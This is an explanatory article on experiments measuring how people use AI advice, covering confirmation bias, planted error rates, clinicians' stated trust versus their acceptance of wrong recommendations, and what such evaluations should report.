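Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their own research, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even in the second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. After reading the AI's answer, people took any support for one of its claims as support for its conclusion.

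Sound research should on average lower confidence in a false answer, so something misled these people, though not necessarily their own bias. On difficult questions, the pages that a non-expert finds may support the wrong answer, and similar pages may have caused the model's error. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having some people research the same questions without seeing an answer and others after seeing the opposite answer.

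#### Two models from 2023

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023, and newer models would probably get more of these questions right. That would raise the deference baseline and make it harder for a non-expert to beat. The most successful method in the first study may also work less well with newer models, because it relied on the chatbot contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that it would not work on a model that is wrong but consistent. The rise in confidence after research could be larger or smaller with a newer model, depending on how persuasive its wrong answers are.

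### How often the AI is wrong in the test

The share of wrong advice in an experiment can determine its conclusion, even if people behave the same way. In the next table, the person from the invented case still adopts right advice 75% of the time and resists wrong advice 33% of the time. Their first answers are right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right.

| AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
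|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 58% |
| 85% | 70% | 82% |
| 95% | 70% | 89% |

The experiment would suggest that people should work without the worst AI, but that the best one helps them a great deal and they should defer to it more. Results from a test with many planted errors therefore need reweighting before anyone applies them to a system that is rarely wrong.

Reweighting would be enough if the two rates stayed the same, but they may not. People who learn that half the answers are wrong have much more reason to check each one than people who have seen 200 right answers in a row, who may also have lost the habit of checking. A high resistance rate in a test full of errors may therefore be a poor measure of vigilance at work. Conversely, reasonable trust can look like bias if participants don't know how often the AI will be wrong, as in the experiments with questions about films.

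Researchers plant errors in the AI's advice because rare errors take many decisions to observe. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the person in the table starts with the right answer and then receives wrong advice in only 7 of 200 decisions. Observing 100 such cases would take nearly 2,900 decisions, compared with fewer than 300 if the AI were wrong half the time. Overall accuracy is not a substitute for measuring resistance to wrong advice. If this person's resistance rate fell from 33% to 10%, the combined score would drop by less than one percentage point, although the additional errors could include missed cancers.

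In some experiments, the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, which yields equal amounts of data on right and wrong advice. Recchia and colleagues also point out that such experiments can't show how people judge an AI they know to be mostly right, which is the usual situation outside the laboratory.

The idea that rare errors make people less vigilant is still largely a prediction for this kind of advice. The experiment with trainee doctors is some evidence against it, because they did not accept more wrong suggestions after a series of right ones. A direct test would randomly assign people to an AI that is wrong 5%, 20% or 50% of the time, place the same few wrong answers late in every version, and compare how often people accepted them.

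### Stated trust and actual acceptance

Asking people how much they trust an AI is easier than recording what they do with its advice, but the answers can mislead. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were wrong. Participants also rated each recommendation on a seven-point scale for trust, transparency and how likely they would be to act on it, and then learned whether it had been right.

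Ratings were on average 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjustment for other factors. Participants therefore noticed some difference, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They rejected 16% of the right ones, a figure that includes some decisions they didn't record in time.

These results are compatible, because trust varies by degree but a person has to either accept or reject a recommendation. Someone whose trust falls from 5 to 4 may still trust the recommendation enough to accept it. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether the people who accepted a wrong recommendation were the ones who had doubts about it.

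Participants made the right choice about 66% of the time, while accepting every AI answer would have scored only 48%. Much of this lead over the deference baseline is due to the AI's poor accuracy. Participants did not give their own diagnosis first, so nobody can calculate the adoption and resistance rates or say how well they would have done alone.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, report a similar contrast from data they collected in 2021. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands, with help from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Over the study, average trust on a 0-to-5 scale fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Yet on examinations where the AI was wrong, seeing its feedback lowered students'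 accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3.

The study does not establish that trust fell too late to protect participants. Each person saw only three examinations, which left little time for lower trust to affect their decisions, and some dropped out before giving a final rating. The accuracy figures are also hard to compare, because participants gave their unaided answers about single images but their final answers about whole examinations, after seeing every image. The extra images should have improved the final answers, so the harm from wrong feedback may have been greater than it appears.

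Confidence is no more reliable as a warning. In the Swedish study, participants' accuracy on the three pictures with wrong suggestions fell from 41% to 25%, while their average confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6. The preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that clinicians assessing children for autism were confident whether or not the AI's suggestion was right. Clinicians still in training were never right when it was wrong, but the study had only 21 clinicians, and the published percentages imply that this result comes from just four decisions.

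### What an evaluation should report

Much of the uncertainty in these studies comes from missing comparisons or counts. An evaluation of how well people decide with an AI should report:

- **Accuracy on the same questions** for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, with a deference baseline calculated from the answers that participants actually received.
- **Every combination of first answer, advice and final answer**, as counts. Readers can then work out the adoption and resistance rates, see how many errors the person and the AI shared, and notice when the totals don't add up.
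- **How often the AI was wrong**, when its errors appeared, and what participants knew or learned about its accuracy.
- **What people did with the advice**, including whether they opened the evidence they could have used to check it. Ratings of trust and confidence are useful additions if the researchers report them separately for right and wrong advice.
- **The time people took and the harm each kind of error would do.** Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including such costs because a person who lowers average accuracy may still prevent a few very damaging mistakes.
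- **The number of decisions behind each percentage**, especially for wrong advice and for small groups such as trainees.
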